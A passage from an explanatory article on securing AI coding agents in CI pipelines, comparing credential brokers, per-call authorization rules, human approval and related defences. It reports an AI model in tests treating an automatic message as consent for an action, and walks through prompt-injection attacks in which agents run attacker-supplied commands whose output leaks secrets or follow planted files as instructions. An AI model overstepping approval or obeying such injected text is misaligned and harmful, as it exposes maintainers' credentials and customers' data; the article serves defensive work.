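GitHub's agent uses credential brokers, programs that hold secrets and make calls for the agent without letting it see them. GitHub's *Frontmatter Reference* also lists an experimental broker that uses OIDC to authenticate the Copilot agent.

A broker is a strong defence against credential theft. In the attacks on Claude Code Action and Gemini CLI, the agent could read a credential that an outsider could then use elsewhere. An agent behind a broker has no such credential to reveal, even if an outsider's text persuades it to try.

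The agent can still use the secret through the broker, so protection against misuse depends on which calls the broker accepts. GitHub's *Custom Safe Outputs* shows a job that holds a token for Notion, a service for shared documents, and adds comments to its pages. The agent supplies both the page and the text, so it can write anything on any page where the token allows comments. GitHub's documentation also describes an integration with Linear, an issue tracker, in which the maintainers choose the issue in advance and the agent supplies only the comment text. Both setups hide the secret equally well, but a steered agent can do much less with Linear.

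A broker for octo-org/shop could hold the AWS credential and offer one operation, which returns the times and messages of the errors in a given hour but not who was logged in. The agent could then read and compare the errors, which it can't do in the split job. It could also quote them in public if it had a way to post. With 24 requests it could collect all of yesterday's errors, so the broker would have to limit how much the agent can retrieve in total as well as per request.

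*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) covers credentials that an agent obtains while it works. In one example, an agent is allowed to spend twenty dollars on one isolated computer with read-only access. It orders the right product at the right price, but the provider delivers it with an administrator credential. Every check on the purchase succeeds, even though the agent now has far more access than anyone intended.

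The system quarantines any credential the provider returns and looks up what that credential permits. If the permissions fit the task's limits, the agent receives a handle, a reference that works only through the broker. A CI token exchange can go wrong in the same way as the purchase. For example, Google's triage job obtained a genuine credential for an account that could impersonate every other service account in its project.

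The limits can also cover combinations of credentials. In Zhu and Wang's example, a task may hold a credential for reading sensitive data or one for publishing, but not both. Such a rule would stop quietfox88's attack.

Zhu and Wang prove eight safety properties, on the assumption that every protected action goes through the broker. They also tested their rules on prepared sequences of events, accepting all 20 harmless sequences and rejecting all 40 unsafe ones. They also connected agents' tool calls to Docker, a program that runs containers. None of the 16 unsafe cases led to an unauthorized request to start a container, and both harmless cases worked. These tests show that the software follows its rules on cases chosen in advance. They don't measure how often the rules would block ordinary work, or whether an attacker could find a route around the broker.

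### A check before each action

A broker can go further and compare each call with the agent's assigned task. Before the call goes out, a program without a model checks the operation, its target and its parameters. For the triage agent, the maintainers might write rules with these results:

| Call the agent proposes | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the errors from 3 p.m. | only the hour given in the issue form, once per run | allowed |
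| Read all of yesterday's errors | only the hour given in the issue form, once per run | refused |
| Label this issue "bug" | only this issue, only three labels | allowed |
| Reply "This is a known crash" | only this issue, only prepared replies | allowed |
| Reply with text from the log | only this issue, only prepared replies | refused |
| Obtain the upload role | not part of triage | refused |

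AWS already checks the operation and target of every request against the role's permissions. But the role's permission to read the log stays the same from one issue to the next, while these rules depend on the issue the agent is handling. A structured task claim could carry these rules to the service. Because the check is deterministic, the same call in the same circumstances always gets the same answer, regardless of the issue's wording.

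The check also blocks the website correction, which labels for secrecy and trust would have allowed. Uploading isn't part of triage, so the program refuses the call even if mira-dev reported the misspelt link and the agent means well.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that systems should decide whether to authorize each tool call when it is made, rather than rely on a broad credential issued at the start. They want each decision to use both a record of who passed authority to the agent, with what limits, and the origin of the content that led to the call. Information-flow labels carry this second kind of information.

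Their paper reviews 89 sources and reports no experiment of its own. It names two main unresolved problems, which are enforcing such decisions while an agent runs and limiting the combined effect of many permitted actions. The second problem arises because a simple checker applies a rule *p* to each call separately, so it accepts a run if *p(c₁)*, *p(c₂)* and so on are all true. But whether customers' data leaks depends on the whole sequence *c₁, c₂, …, cₙ*. For example, a log lookup followed by a public comment could leak data even if each call is permitted. The checker therefore has to keep a record of earlier calls, and somebody has to anticipate the dangerous combinations.

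Ibrahim and Li have built a working system that lets a person delegate authority to an agent under conditions, such as an expiry after ten seconds, and checks those conditions whenever the agent acts. It adds the conditions to the organization's existing access rules, so those rules don't have to be rewritten for agents. They support the design with proofs and with measurements of how much time the extra checks take on large artificial sets of rules. Speed matters for adoption, but the measurements don't show how many attacks the rules would stop.

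The rules can be written for triage because the task is narrow. For the repair agent, "edit the checkout file" is a correct rule, but it allows the agent to add a back door as well as make a repair.

### Human approval

A person can judge content that fixed rules can't. On GitHub, maintainers can require a person's approval for a job by assigning it to a protected environment. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* recommends such approval for starting production jobs, for operations across repositories and for security-sensitive actions. In Agentic Workflows, maintainers can require it for the jobs that carry out the agent's requests.

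What mira-dev approves depends on when the agent runs. If it runs inside the protected job, she has to approve the workflow before the agent has read the issue, so she can't know what action it will request. If the agent has already finished and the protected job only carries out its requests, she can read the exact comment or patch before approving it.

A cloud credential can also depend on an approval. If the trust policy accepts only jobs from an environment that always requires a reviewer, the customer can infer that somebody approved this particular job. This is one of the few ways a pipeline identity can provide evidence about a single action, although it doesn't show whether the reviewer read anything before approving.

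What she sees depends largely on how the maintainers set up the workflow. GitHub's approval applies to a job, so the text of a proposed comment may be in a stored file that she has to open. The maintainers can spare her that step by printing the text in the run's summary. GitHub's staged mode similarly previews an agent's requests without carrying them out. A pull request shows every changed line, and if the detection job has warned about it, GitHub also adds a review that requests changes, with the reason and a link to the logs. A reviewer would notice a list of customers' email addresses far more easily than a subtle flaw in a payment function.

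The warning by South and colleagues about too many permission prompts is plausible, but it isn't a measurement, so the maintainers of octo-org/shop can't use it to determine how many requests a day are too many. If attacks are rare, a reviewer may approve hundreds of harmless requests before she sees a bad one, which gives her little reason to stay alert. The maintainers should therefore require approval only for rare and serious actions, such as publishing the website, and let scripts handle labels and prepared replies.

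Approval also requires a person to respond. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission but often treated an automatic message as consent. A protected environment is safer in this respect because the job waits if nobody responds.

### Safe steps that add up to a leak

Each of these measures can work as designed and still leave a gap where one part of the system passes data to another. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes attacks by Elad Meged of Novee Security. He tested agents in the repositories of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, using the configurations that the companies ship or recommend.

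In the basic attack, a pull request contains a tidy bug report with a few shell commands. The agent proposes to run them, and the software around it approves them because they look safe. The software then posts the output on the pull request, as it normally does. Approving a command that only reads data and publishing its result are each reasonable, but together they can publish a secret.

Anthropic's workflow leaked secrets this way. Meged reported several variants, and Anthropic fixed each one and paid him. Meged says that he learned from each fix where to look next, and that his last method recovered secrets without an outside connection, a write or a log entry.

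In Google's case, a restriction that the operator had configured had no effect when the command ran, much like the allowlist that Gemini CLI did not enforce in Lisichkin's test. Google's advisory rates the problem 10.0, the highest possible severity score. In OpenAI's Codex, when workflow stages shared a folder, a later stage could treat files that an earlier stage had written as trusted instructions. The same danger exists in any workflow that separates its stages but not their files.

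Meged calls prompt injection "just the delivery mechanism" and blames the way the surrounding software decides what to trust. Novee builds agents for automated security testing, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The article also gives no success rates. Still, Anthropic's payments and Google's advisory are good evidence that the flaws were real.

He recommends that each stage recheck data when using it, even if an earlier stage approved it. Teams should trace every path from the agent's output to a stage with other permissions. In octo-org/shop, one path leads from the agent's answer to the lookup script, and another from a label to any workflow it triggers. If the shop also used a repair agent, a third would lead from that agent's pull request through the main branch to the upload job.

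For the triage agent, splitting the job would do the most good, since it removes both the credential and the freedom to write a reply. The repair agent needs more freedom, so its maintainers would have to rely more on review. The table compares the measures for each way in which a run can go wrong:

| Measure | Credential theft | Misuse inside the job | Overstepping without an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
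| Short-lived, key-bound tokens | make a copied token nearly useless | no effect | no effect |
| Narrow permissions | limit what a thief can do | enough only if every permitted action is harmless | enough only if every permitted action is harmless |
| Information-flow labels | can keep secrets out of public text | block leaks, but also some legitimate work | block leaks, but not the website correction |
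| Separate job for the credential | leaves the agent no cloud credential to reveal | limits a stranger to the answers the script accepts | limits the agent to the answers the script accepts |
| Sandbox and firewall | block many ways to find a secret or send it out | don't stop leaks through permitted comments | block unlisted destinations, unless the agent finds a weakness |
| Credential broker | hides the secret from the agent | depends on the calls it accepts | depends on the calls it accepts |
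| Check before each action | no effect on a credential used outside the checked route | refuses calls outside the task, but misses harmful content and unforeseen combinations | refuses the website correction |
| Detection by another model | may notice a key in the output | may notice an attack, but the same text may mislead it | may notice an action outside the task |
| Human approval | too late if the secret has already left | works if the reviewer reads the exact action | works if the reviewer knows the limits of the task |
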